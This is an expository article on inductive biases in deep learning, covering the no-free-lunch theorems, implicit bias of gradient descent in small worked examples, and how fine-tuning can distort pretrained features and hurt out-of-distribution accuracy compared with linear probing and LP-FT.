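# Inductive biases in deep learning and how they are measured

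## What an inductive bias is and why a change of data exposes it

The inductive bias of a learning system is whatever leads it to one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. A large network can usually match those examples in many ways. These solutions can differ on almost any other input, so what a network does with a new input depends on both the data and the bias.

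The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell's 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey, quote Mitchell's definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict agreement with the examples. A bias in this sense need not be a fault. Someone who draws a straight line through five points that line up has used a bias, and probably a good one. The usage has hardly changed since, and Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) cite Mitchell for much the same definition in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*.

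### Why every learner needs one

Mitchell asserted the need for biases in his title, and Wolpert (1996) proved it in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. His proof was the first of what are now called the "no free lunch" theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use an example about oatmeal to give a small version of the argument.

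A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Each bowl is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight. A learner tastes six of the bowls. Only four of the 256 labelings agree with what it has tasted, because each of the two remaining bowls could still be tasty or not. The learner then predicts those two. Whatever it predicts, one of the four labelings makes both predictions right, one makes both wrong, and two make one right and one wrong, so the average error is one half. This is true of every learning method, including coin-tossing, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the learner chose its predictions.

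In Wolpert's general form of the result, for any two algorithms, each has the lower error on unseen inputs for "as many" possible truths as the other. This is true even of cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that is most accurate on held-out data, and "anti-cross-validation", which deliberately chooses the least accurate. The result holds when a prediction is scored only as right or wrong, but with squared error, as Wolpert noted in a working paper, some algorithms beat others even without any assumptions about the problem.

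The theorem implies less about real data than people often think. The average gives all labellings equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next bowl is still fifty-fifty however many the learner has tasted. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need the average, which is that any method that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. So no learner is universal, and each has some bias that determines where it succeeds. They add that many standard algorithms also take as input a model that the user chooses, and that such an algorithm can be justified relative to that choice.

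In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) present evidence against the equal weighting. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short program. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. The labels of real datasets do compress well, which the researchers showed by using trained networks to compress them. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small image network on the result. The network predicted well even though these images had no spatial structure, and a bound based only on how far the researchers could compress the network accounted for nearly all of that performance.

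Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already answered arguments of this type. The theorems imply that a learner does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets. They do not imply that those problems are uniformly distributed, and showing that they are not does not establish which learner they favour. An appeal to short programs is one more assumption about the distribution. That seems right, but Goldblum and colleagues support their assumption with measurements, and the disagreement is about how widely those measurements apply. On either view, a bias helps only when it matches the problem, and a bias that matches one source of data may not match another.

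### Hard and soft biases

A hard bias excludes some functions, while a soft bias leaves every function available and only ranks them. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) gives the convolutional network, long the standard design for images, as the textbook example of a hard bias. It can be derived from a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, by removing the connections between distant pixels and making the remaining ones use the same weights at every position. Each layer can then respond only to local patterns, and it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears.

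A softer version of this bias keeps all the connections and adds two penalties to the loss, the number that training minimizes. One penalizes any weight that a convolutional network lacks, and the other penalizes any difference between weights that it would share. The network can then break these rules, but doing so increases the penalty.

Wilson's running example is a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J, with a loss that adds the penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² (γ greater than 1) to the usual misfit. The penalty is larger for a cubic term than for a linear term with the same coefficient. If the data lie on a line, many high-order polynomials pass through them, and the penalty favours the straight one. The fit still uses higher-order terms as needed when the data curve. On three regression problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this type of penalty did as well as or better than both an unpenalised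 15th-order polynomial and a 2nd-order one, at every training set size.

This is a simplicity bias, where "simple" means reliance on low-order terms. The word has many other meanings, and a function can be simple in one sense and complicated in another. *Quantifying modern inductive biases for deep learning*, a course project at the University of Wisconsin, lists seven meanings used in recent work on neural networks, including low frequency, low sensitivity to small changes in the input, and low rank in the weight matrices.

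Wilson concludes that hard biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, based partly on an experiment with molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate. A soft preference for rotational symmetry worked about as well as building the symmetry in, and much better where the symmetry was only approximate. Hard biases can also fail to hold exactly. Trained vision transformers, which have no built-in rule about position, can treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do, because coarse sampling inside the convolutional network breaks its symmetry. Unlike a soft preference, though, a constraint that really holds is guaranteed to cover every input, including inputs unlike anything in training.

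### Where a bias can sit

*The Relativity of Induction (2020)* traces the bias of a deep network to its architecture, initial weights, optimisation algorithm, training procedure, early stopping, regularisation and loss function. The data also contribute, since the choice of examples determines which alternatives remain possible. So does pretraining, a first round of training on a large general dataset, because it produces the initial weights for the next round. Researchers use "implicit bias" for the part that comes from the training procedure and isn't written into the loss.

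*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias (2025)* describes meta-learning, which tunes a network's initial weights across many tasks without changing its architecture. A network that starts from these weights can learn a new task from far less data than one that starts from random weights. Comparisons within a single architecture cannot show whether good initial weights can override the architecture's influence.

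Singh and colleagues varied architecture and optimisation separately. They trained one-layer transformers, the design behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. These networks first memorise the training sums and only much later get new ones right. The length of that delay depended on where the researchers placed a normalisation step, which rescales the numbers passing through the network without changing its capacity. Networks generalised fastest when only the input to the feed-forward block was normalised. When the inputs that set the attention scores were normalised, the network did not generalise within 10,000 passes through the data. Higher learning rates shortened the delay, as did stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. How quickly a network fitted the training sums did not predict how soon it got new ones right.

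A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and uses for its output. Many older models have the form f(x) = w·φ(x), a weighted sum of features φ chosen in advance. A neural network, in Wilson's notation, is f(x) = w·φ(x, v), where training sets both w and v. The layers that compute φ are the feature extractor, and the last linear layer, w, is the head. An inductive bias can affect which features the extractor computes or how heavily the head weights them. Feature learning is change in φ during training, as opposed to reweighting fixed features. For example, two photographs of different faces turned to the same angle differ in most of their pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle can compute nearly the same features for both.

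Specialists disagree about how much the optimiser contributes. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, call its role crucial. Wilson accepts that optimisers can improve generalisation but thinks respectable generalisation does not require their biases. Part of the disagreement depends on which test one has in mind. Two optimisers could produce networks that are equally accurate on familiar data but make different predictions on unfamiliar data.

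### One training point, many answers

A simple example is a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained only on the input x = (1, 2) with the answer y = 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example perfectly, and these solutions form a line. The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than the data can determine. Each point on the line is an interpolating solution, a setting of the weights that fits every training example.

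Gradient descent, the basic training method for neural networks, works out how the loss changes with each weight and then takes a small step downhill. For a linear model trained on one example x with target 5, the squared error is (w·x − 5)² and its gradient with respect to w is 2(w·x − 5)x. The bracket is a number, so it affects only the length of the step and whether the weights move in the direction of x or the opposite direction.

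The first run starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate, or step-size factor, of 0.05. The prediction is 0 and the error is −5, so the first step adds 0.5 × (1, 2), giving (0.5, 1). The next step adds half as much, giving (0.75, 1.5), and the weights approach (1, 2). A second run starts at (3, 0), where the prediction is 3, and moves through (3.2, 0.4) and (3.3, 0.6) towards (3.4, 0.8). Both runs move parallel to (1, 2) and stop where they reach the line.

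Preferring the fitting weights with the smallest sum of absolute values instead gives a third solution, (0, 2.5), which does not use the first coordinate.

| Weights | Where they come from | Prediction for (1, 2) | For (2, 4) | For (0, 1) | For (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | gradient descent from (0, 0) | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| (3.4, 0.8) | gradient descent from (3, 0) | 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 6 |
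| (0, 2.5) | smallest sum of absolute weights | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Suppose the training data come from a source in which the second coordinate is always twice the first. New inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID) data. The three solutions give the same output on every such input, so ID testing cannot distinguish them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, where the second coordinate may not be twice the first. On the OOD input (0, 1), the solutions' outputs range from 0.8 to 2.5. Real networks are rarely this simple, and their fitting solutions can also differ on ID inputs. But a distribution shift, which is a difference between training data and later data, can reveal differences that ID accuracy does not.

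The last column shows where the gap comes from. The input (2, −1) is at right angles to the training input, so gradient steps leave its prediction at the starting value, 0 in one run and 6 in the other. The input (0, 1) equals 0.4 × (1, 2) − 0.2 × (2, −1). The training example fixes the first part's contribution to the prediction at 2. The second part's contribution is 0, −1.2 or 0.5, depending entirely on the inductive bias.

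The same reasoning works with any number of examples. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its own input, so the total change in the weights is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, which means it stays in their span. *Direction Matters (2020)* makes the same point about stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. So if gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting point. Any other perfect fit differs from this one by a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is farther from the start. Gunasekar and colleagues show that in linear models the step size and batch size don't affect which solution gradient descent reaches, and that neither does momentum, which carries some of each step over into the next, if the weights start at zero.

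Other methods can reach different fitting solutions depending on the step size. Gunasekar and colleagues found this when they used the same input with a target of 1 and ran natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the current weights. When the loss has no finite minimum, as is common in classification, the weights grow forever, so the bias has to be described by the direction they converge to. For plain gradient descent on separable data, this is the maximum-margin direction.

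Changing how the model's weights are written can steer even plain gradient descent towards the third solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) works through a method that writes each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and trains the u's. Each weight then moves at a speed proportional to its own size, so a weight near zero barely changes. In the example, the second weight has the larger gradient and grows at twice the relative rate of the first, so it becomes much larger. With very small steps, starting both weights at 0.01 leads to about (0.16, 2.42), and starting both at 0.0001 leads to about (0.02, 2.49). As the starting value shrinks to zero, the endpoint approaches (0, 2.5). The data and the loss are unchanged, and so are the functions the model can represent, provided the weights are not negative.

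This is only partly true of a deep network. Updates to its first layer are combinations of training inputs, and updates to its head are combinations of the features of those inputs. But the features change during training, so the closest-solution rule does not hold in general. When a pretrained network trains further on narrow data, its features can change for some inputs and not for others, which causes what researchers call feature distortion.

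### How researchers measure a bias

The most exact method is the one just used, a proof in a model simple enough to solve. It shows which solution training reaches and why, but only under certain assumptions. Zhao notes that many of these results assume training reaches a perfect fit, and that randomness, large steps or an adaptive optimiser can change the path. Plausible extensions of these results can also fail. When the thing to learn is a matrix written as a product of two factors, gradient descent does not in general find the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the matrix counterpart of the sum of absolute weights), although that was a natural guess. A theorem about a linear model is a good source of hypotheses about a deep network, but they still have to be tested on the deep network.

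A second approach skips training: researchers repeatedly draw a network's weights at random and record which function it computes. The frequencies estimate the prior over functions, the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function, and they isolate what architecture and initialisation contribute. Goldblum and colleagues did something similar with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They had randomly initialised copies generate sequences of ten binary symbols and scored each sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. The copies generated sequences with short blocks exponentially more often, before training on any text. Pretrained copies showed the same preference more strongly, so in this experiment random sampling gave the direction of the bias but not its full size.

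To study a network that is already trained, researchers can edit the test inputs. Often two features both predict the label throughout the training data, but only one of them, the core feature, still predicts it under the shift of interest. The other is called a spurious feature. Researchers can build inputs in which the two features conflict, or in which one is suppressed, and see from the network's answers which feature it relied on. The input (0, 1) tested the toy model this way by removing the first coordinate. The method suits networks far too large to analyse by hand. However, edited inputs can also be strange in ways the experimenter didn't intend, so a drop in accuracy may reflect that strangeness rather than the missing feature.

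The remaining method is to construct a small training dataset that leaves a chosen question open, train many copies of a network on it from different starting points, and see which answers they learn. The single point (1, 2) was such a dataset. A small dataset may poorly represent the one that matters, but retraining on it takes little compute, and the experimenter can change one factor at a time, such as the starting weights or the optimiser, to find out which of them the preference depends on.

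## How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

Developers often build a classifier by adapting a pretrained network to a smaller dataset. Linear probing (LP) trains a new head and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. Fine-tuning (FT) trains every layer, starting from the pretrained features and a new head with random or zero weights. Fine-tuning became the default because it usually gives better in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that it can give worse out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy than linear probing. On average, fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points better ID and 7 points worse OOD. They explained this with a theorem about a network simple enough to analyse. The explanation also led to a fix, LP-FT, which runs linear probing first and then fine-tunes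 all the layers, starting from the resulting head.

### The model

The theorem is about the model f(x) = v·Bx. The input x is a list of d numbers, the matrix B turns it into k features, and the head v weights the features and adds them up. The two layers multiply into a single list of weights, w = Bᵀv, so the model can represent only linear functions, like the two-weight model in the previous section. However, the extra layer changes which linear function training reaches.

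The correct answers have the same form, y = v\*·B\*x, where B\* holds the ideal features and v\* is the ideal head. Kumar and colleagues assume that pretraining supplies a starting matrix B₀ close to B\*, which is most plausible when the pretraining data covered both ID and OOD kinds of input. Both matrices have orthonormal rows. Rotating the features and the head together leaves the function unchanged, so they measure the distance between B₀ and B\* after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

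The training inputs span a subspace S with m dimensions, where m is smaller than d − k. Kumar and colleagues give the example of inputs with 10,000 dimensions, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 dimensions. OOD inputs vary in every direction, including those outside S. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

### Which features change

Write eᵢ = v·Bxᵢ − yᵢ for the error on training example i. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, and its gradients are

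∇ᵥL = 2 Σ eᵢ Bxᵢ  and  ∇_B L = 2 Σ eᵢ v xᵢᵀ.

Each row of the second gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, as in the previous section's linear model. An input u orthogonal to all of them therefore keeps its pretrained features, Bu, however long training runs. The features of inputs inside S generally change. An input with components both inside and outside S ends up with a mixture of new and old features.

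This uneven change is feature distortion. If training rescaled all the features by the same amount, the head could compensate, but here the same head has to work with both changed and unchanged features.

### How the head and the features are linked

The size of the distortion depends on how far the head has to move. Under gradient flow, v vᵀ changes at the rate −2 Σ eᵢ (Bxᵢvᵀ + v xᵢᵀBᵀ). Working out the rate of change of BBᵀ gives exactly the same expression. The difference

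v vᵀ − B Bᵀ

therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. Researchers call this property balancedness, and Kumar and colleagues take it from earlier work that includes Du, Hu and Lee's *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018).

With a single feature, B is one row of numbers, and balancedness means that v² − ‖B‖² stays constant during training. When the head v grows in magnitude, the features must grow too, and they can grow only in directions spanned by the training inputs. A head that starts far from its ideal value therefore can't reach it without changing the features.

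### A case in two dimensions

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of a network that has two inputs and one feature. To put numbers on it, let the true weights be (1, 1) and the pretrained features be B₀ = (0.707, 0.707). These features are perfect because they point in the same direction as the true weights. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with the label 1.

Linear probing solves 0.707v = 1, which gives v = 1.414. The combined weights are (1, 1), which is correct for every input, including those unlike the training example.

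Fine-tuning starts with the same features B and a head v of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves only the head, to 0.141, because the gradient for B is a multiple of v, which is still zero. The second step moves the head to 0.269 and the features to (0.733, 0.707). The second coordinate of B never changes because the training input is zero there.

If the steps are very small, two equations determine where fine-tuning ends. Fitting the example requires v·b₁ = 1, where b₁ is the first coordinate of B. Balancedness requires v² − b₁² − 0.5 to stay at its starting value of −1. The solution is B = (1.13, 0.707) and v = 0.88. The network now correctly predicts 1 for (1, 0), but it predicts 0.62 for (0, 1), where the correct value is also 1. The head needed to reach 1.41, but it stopped at 0.88 because b₁ also grew. That growth raised the prediction for the training input but not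 for (0, 1).

Other starting heads lead to other solutions, all of which fit the training example perfectly:

| Starting head | Final features B | Final head v | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.13, 0.71) | 0.88 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | (0.88, 0.71) | 1.13 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.41, from linear probing | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.71) | 1.94 | 1 | 1.37 |
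| −1.41 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −1.41 | 1 | −1 |

The third row shows LP-FT, where the probed head already fits the example, so every gradient is zero and the weights don't change. In the last row, the head starts with the right size but the wrong sign. It can't cross zero without breaking balancedness, so the first feature weight changes sign instead, and the prediction for (0, 1) is −1.

### The lower bound on OOD error

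Theorem 3.3 of the study extends this to any number of dimensions. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD inputs and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. σ_min(Σ) is the mean squared size of the OOD inputs along the direction where that size is smallest. If all the OOD data lay in the training subspace, this factor and the bound would both be zero.

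The head alignment error φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, with φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|. It is large when the head starts at zero and usually large when the head is random. Kumar and colleagues prove that φ is unlikely to be close to zero for normally distributed starting weights of any variance. Because φ compares squares, it is the same for a head and its exact opposite. In the last row of the table, φ is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the prediction is off by 2.

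The principal angle θ_max describes how the features are oriented relative to the training data. The rows of B₀ span the k-dimensional subspace of input directions that the features respond to. Each unit vector in this subspace has a component orthogonal to the training span, and cos θ_max is the length of the shortest such component. In the two-dimensional case, the feature points at 45 degrees to the training input, so the cosine is 0.707. The cosine is zero when some direction that the features respond to lies entirely within the training span. In two dimensions, that would mean B₀ = (1, 0), and fine-tuning would then only rescale the feature.

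The feature error ε is the distance between the pretrained and ideal features. It appears in the bound with a minus sign because the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning can partly cancel. This can happen even in two dimensions. With B₀ = (0.6, 0.8), which gives too much weight to the second coordinate, linear probing predicts 1.33 for (0, 1), while fine-tuning from a zero head predicts 0.73, which is closer to the correct value of 1. With B₀ = (0.8, 0.6), the errors don't cancel, and linear probing predicts 0.75 while fine-tuning predicts 0.51. Kumar and colleagues expect cancellation to be unlikely in general, but their proof doesn't rule it out.

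For the original example with perfect features, and OOD inputs with unit variance in every direction, the formula gives 0.24, while the true root-mean-square error at the end of training is 0.38. The proof drops constant factors, so the formula indicates how the error scales but not its exact size. It also weakens as the number of features grows. With the dimensions Kumar and colleagues suggest and randomly oriented subspaces, cos θ_max would be roughly 0.6, and dividing by √k = 10 gives about 0.06.

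### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes that fine-tuning reaches a low out-of-distribution (OOD) error at some point, then derives what this implies about the initial head.

Outside the training span, the features are still those of B₀, which are close to ideal, so the head must be close to v\* to predict correctly there. This step needs the principal angle condition, cos θ_max > 0. It ensures that every combination of the k features can arise from some input outside the training span, so an error in any part of the head would affect predictions there.

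We also assume the network is accurate overall, so Bᵀv is close to w\*. Balancedness limits how large B can be, so the small difference between v and v\* stays small after multiplication by Bᵀ. Therefore, Bᵀv\* is also close to w\*. The same was true of the pretrained features, because B₀ᵀv\* is close to B\*ᵀv\* = w\*.

Now multiply the balancedness equation by v\* on both sides:

(v₀·v\*)² − ‖B₀ᵀv\*‖² = (v·v\*)² − ‖Bᵀv\*‖².

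Both squared lengths are close to ‖w\*‖², so they nearly cancel. This leaves (v₀·v\*)² close to (v·v\*)², which is close to (v\*·v\*)². Fine-tuning can therefore reach a low OOD error only if the head alignment error was small from the beginning.

In the two-dimensional case, predicting the output for (0, 1) correctly requires a head of 1.41. If the head starts at zero, b₁ would then have to grow to 1.58 to preserve balancedness, and the prediction for the training input would be 2.24 instead of 1. The network can therefore predict either output correctly, but not both.

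The argument holds whenever training stops, so early stopping doesn't help. In the linear model, the prediction for (0, 1) is always 0.707 times the head, and the head climbs steadily from 0 to 0.88, so stopping sooner would only make the prediction worse. The model's poor OOD accuracy therefore doesn't come from fine-tuning passing through a good solution and then overfitting, though that would be a natural explanation.

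### Linear probing, fine-tuning and LP-FT compared

Kumar and colleagues also prove that the OOD error of linear probing is at most proportional to the feature error ε, since a lower bound on fine-tuning's error doesn't by itself show that linear probing is better. Theorem 3.5 combines the two bounds to show that, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to the lowest OOD error that fine-tuning reaches at any time converges to zero in probability.

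The theorem requires the ideal features to have components both inside and outside the training span. If a feature had no component inside the span, the training data would contain no information about how to weight it, and linear probing would fail too. Randomly oriented subspaces satisfy both conditions with probability one.

Fine-tuning does better than linear probing on in-distribution (ID) data. Linear probing can only reweight the k pretrained features, and if those features are slightly wrong, generally no linear head can fit training data that span more than k dimensions. Fine-tuning can adjust the features to fit the data. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning has zero ID error and linear probing has positive ID error (Proposition 3.6). This result assumes that fine-tuning converges to a local minimum of the loss, which is always a global minimum in a two-layer linear network.

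An example with three inputs and one feature shows both effects. The true weights are (1, 1, 1), and the pretrained features, B₀ = (0.70, 0.50, 0.51), are slightly wrong. The training examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both labeled 1. The OOD input is (0, 0, 1).

| Method | Final head | Prediction for (1, 0, 0) | For (0, 1, 0) | For (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.62 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
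| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 1.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| LP-FT | 1.63 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

Linear probing misses both training labels because it adjusts only the head, a single number, which can't correct two different errors. Fine-tuning gets both labels right but does much worse on the OOD input. LP-FT also gets both right, but its head barely changes in the second stage, from 1.62 to 1.63, so it keeps linear probing's OOD prediction.

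LP-FT starts fine-tuning from a linearly probed head because the damage in the theorem comes from a badly aligned starting head, and linear probing finds a well-aligned one with little compute. The formal result covers less than the example, since Proposition 3.7 assumes perfect pretrained features. Under that assumption, fine-tuning from a randomly initialised head gives a positive OOD error at all times, while fine-tuning from a probed head gives zero. Linear probing has already found the exact solution, so all the gradients are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Linear probing alone would do just as well. Kumar and colleagues call this a first-cut result. With imperfect features, the path of fine-tuning has no known formula in general. They could use balancedness to derive a lower bound on the error, but not the upper bound that a guarantee for LP-FT would need.

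### How far the argument reaches

Even for linear networks, the theorem is limited. It shows that fine-tuning makes errors in some directions outside the training span, but a real OOD dataset might vary mostly in directions where fine-tuning does little harm. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that one could replace the largest principal angle with the smallest, which would imply errors in every direction outside the span, but their proof method needs the largest. The factor σ_min(Σ) also depends on the direction in which the OOD data vary least, and for images that variation could be tiny. Kumar and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the OOD data have more than k directions outside the training span.

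The comparison also depends on good features and a large shift. If the features are poor, the bound can fall below zero and so rule nothing out, and adjusting the features may help on OOD data too. If the OOD inputs lie almost within the training span, fine-tuning gets them nearly right along with the ID inputs. If the training set is very small, even ID test inputs can fall outside the training span, and fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on those as well.

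Real networks are not linear. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network's outputs as linear in small changes to its weights. In this approximation, the change in the features of an input x is

η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting head and δᵢ is the initial prediction error on training example i. The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how far the features of x and xᵢ depend on the same weights. In the linear model it is proportional to x·xᵢ, so it vanishes for inputs at right angles to the training data, and Tomihari and Sato recover the result that those features never change. In a transformer it need not vanish for such inputs, so there may be no clean division between features that change and features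 that don't.

The formula gives two reasons why LP-FT changes features less. Linear probing reduces the errors δᵢ, as Kumar and colleagues had argued, and it also makes the head larger. Doubling the head's weights doubles the feature change that each error causes but quadruples the resulting change in the output, so the network can fit the data with less feature change. Tomihari and Sato measured this in RoBERTa, a transformer language model. On one small text-classification dataset, linear probing increased the norm of the head from about 0.95 to 24.8, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.96. When they rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes.

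In the two-dimensional example, by contrast, a head that was too large overshot. The results differ because the example is a regression problem, where the head has one correct size. In classification, multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number doesn't change which class the model chooses, but it does change the probabilities. Tomihari and Sato found that LP-FT can make a model overconfident, and that rescaling the outputs after training largely corrects this. Their formula describes only a single pass of gradient descent near the starting weights, and they tested it only on language models.

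The kernel approximation leaves out cases where the new task needs a feature that pretraining never produced. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study such a case in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Their labels are a sum of several ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The pretrained network has all but one of these units, plus a spare unit with very small weights in a random direction. Linear probing gives the old units the wrong head weights, because those units partly compensate for the missing one. Once the second stage of LP-FT begins to learn the missing unit, the head weights have to readjust, and the old features change with them.

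In an experiment with 20 pretrained features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT did well at first and then deteriorated. Boursier and Flammarion measured distortion by refitting the head to the original pretraining task and recording the remaining error. By the end, LP-FT had distorted the pretrained features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning had. The mechanism in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues can't explain this, because it requires input directions outside the span of the training data, and 4,000 random examples span all 500 dimensions. The examples still don't determine the solution, because the network has more than 10,000 weights.

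Training the head much faster than the features from start to finish worked better. Boursier and Flammarion analyse an idealised version in which the head is completely refitted after every tiny change to the features. They prove that the network then learns the missing feature and leaves the old ones essentially unchanged, using a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, however many features it already has. Penalising changes to the pretrained feature weights also worked well in their experiment. Kumar and colleagues had tried milder versions of both ideas on one image dataset, including a tenfold higher learning rate for the head. Both improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but LP-FT did better still. The best method probably depends on whether the new task needs features that the network lacks.

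### One loss, several solutions

Fine-tuning and LP-FT minimise the same loss over the same weights, and in the examples above both reach zero training error. Only the starting head differs, so the difference in their OOD predictions is a difference in implicit bias. Linear probing also has a hard bias, because its features are fixed.

The starting function alone doesn't determine the outcome either. A two-layer network with pretrained features and a head of zero outputs zero for every input, and so does the one-layer model from the previous section when its weights start at (0, 0). After training on the input (1, 0) with the label 1, the one-layer model has weights (1, 0) and predicts 0 for the input (0, 1), while the two-layer network predicts 0.62. The pretrained features contain information that doesn't affect the network's starting function, and fine-tuning uses some of it.

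The solution that fine-tuning reaches has an exact formula in diagonal linear networks, a simpler kind of network in which each input coordinate has its own feature weight multiplied by its own head weight. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) reset the head to a chosen size after pretraining and started fine-tuning from the zero function. They proved that, of all the solutions that fit the new data, fine-tuning finds the one with the smallest total penalty on its coefficients. The form of the penalty depends on the pretrained coefficients and the scale of the starting weights.

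At one extreme the penalty is Σ βᵢ²/|βᵢ,pre|, where βᵢ is the new coefficient on coordinate i and βᵢ,pre is the pretrained one. If a coordinate's pretrained coefficient is ten times as large, the same new coefficient adds a tenth as much to the penalty. At another extreme the penalty is the sum of the new coefficients' absolute values, which favours solutions that use few coordinates and doesn't depend on pretraining. If the new head is very large, the penalty is the sum of the new coefficients' squares, and pretraining again has no influence. Anguita and colleagues show that a network can't have the strongest bias toward pretrained coordinates and the strongest bias toward few coordinates at once, although intermediate settings give some of each.

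The balance depends partly on the relative scale of the two layers before pretraining. In these networks, the relative scale doesn't affect the function learned in pretraining, but it does affect how pretraining divides each coefficient between the feature weight and the head weight. Two pretrained networks can therefore compute the same function and still fine-tune to different solutions on the same data.

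Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 image network on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning. With intermediate amounts of data, shrinking the head before fine-tuning also improved accuracy. Tomihari and Sato found that a larger head keeps the features closer to their pretrained state. The two results are compatible because preserving features and refining them are different aims. A smaller head lets fine-tuning refine the features more, which helps when the new task needs only some of what the network has learned.

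## What ten distribution shifts showed about fine-tuning

The theorem about feature distortion covers only linear networks, so Kumar and colleagues also compared the three methods on deep image networks, using six training datasets and ten OOD test sets. Average ID accuracy was 85.1% for fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT. Average OOD accuracy, in the same order, was 59.3%, 66.2% and 68.9%.

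### The datasets and the pretrained networks

In every test, the training images and the OOD images show the same classes but come from different sources. In DomainNet, the network trains on sketches of 40 kinds of object, and the OOD images are photographs, paintings and clip art. Living-17 has 17 groups of animals, with different members in training and testing. For bears, the network trains on black bears and sloth bears and is tested on brown bears and polar bears. Entity-30 works the same way with 30 broader groups, such as fruit and insects. FMoW has satellite images in 62 categories, with images of North America for training and of Africa and Europe for testing. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, has two OOD tests. ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has four.

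The theory requires good pretrained features, so the researchers chose a pretrained network to suit each dataset. Most were ResNet-50s, convolutional networks with 50 layers. MoCo-v2 pretrains a network without labels by teaching it to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. MoCo-TP adapts this method to satellite images. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million images by matching each one to its caption.

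| Training data | Pretrained network | OOD test | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v2 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v2 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 | other members of each group | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2 | other members of each group | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet sketches | CLIP | photographs, paintings, clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
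| FMoW, North America | MoCo-TP | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
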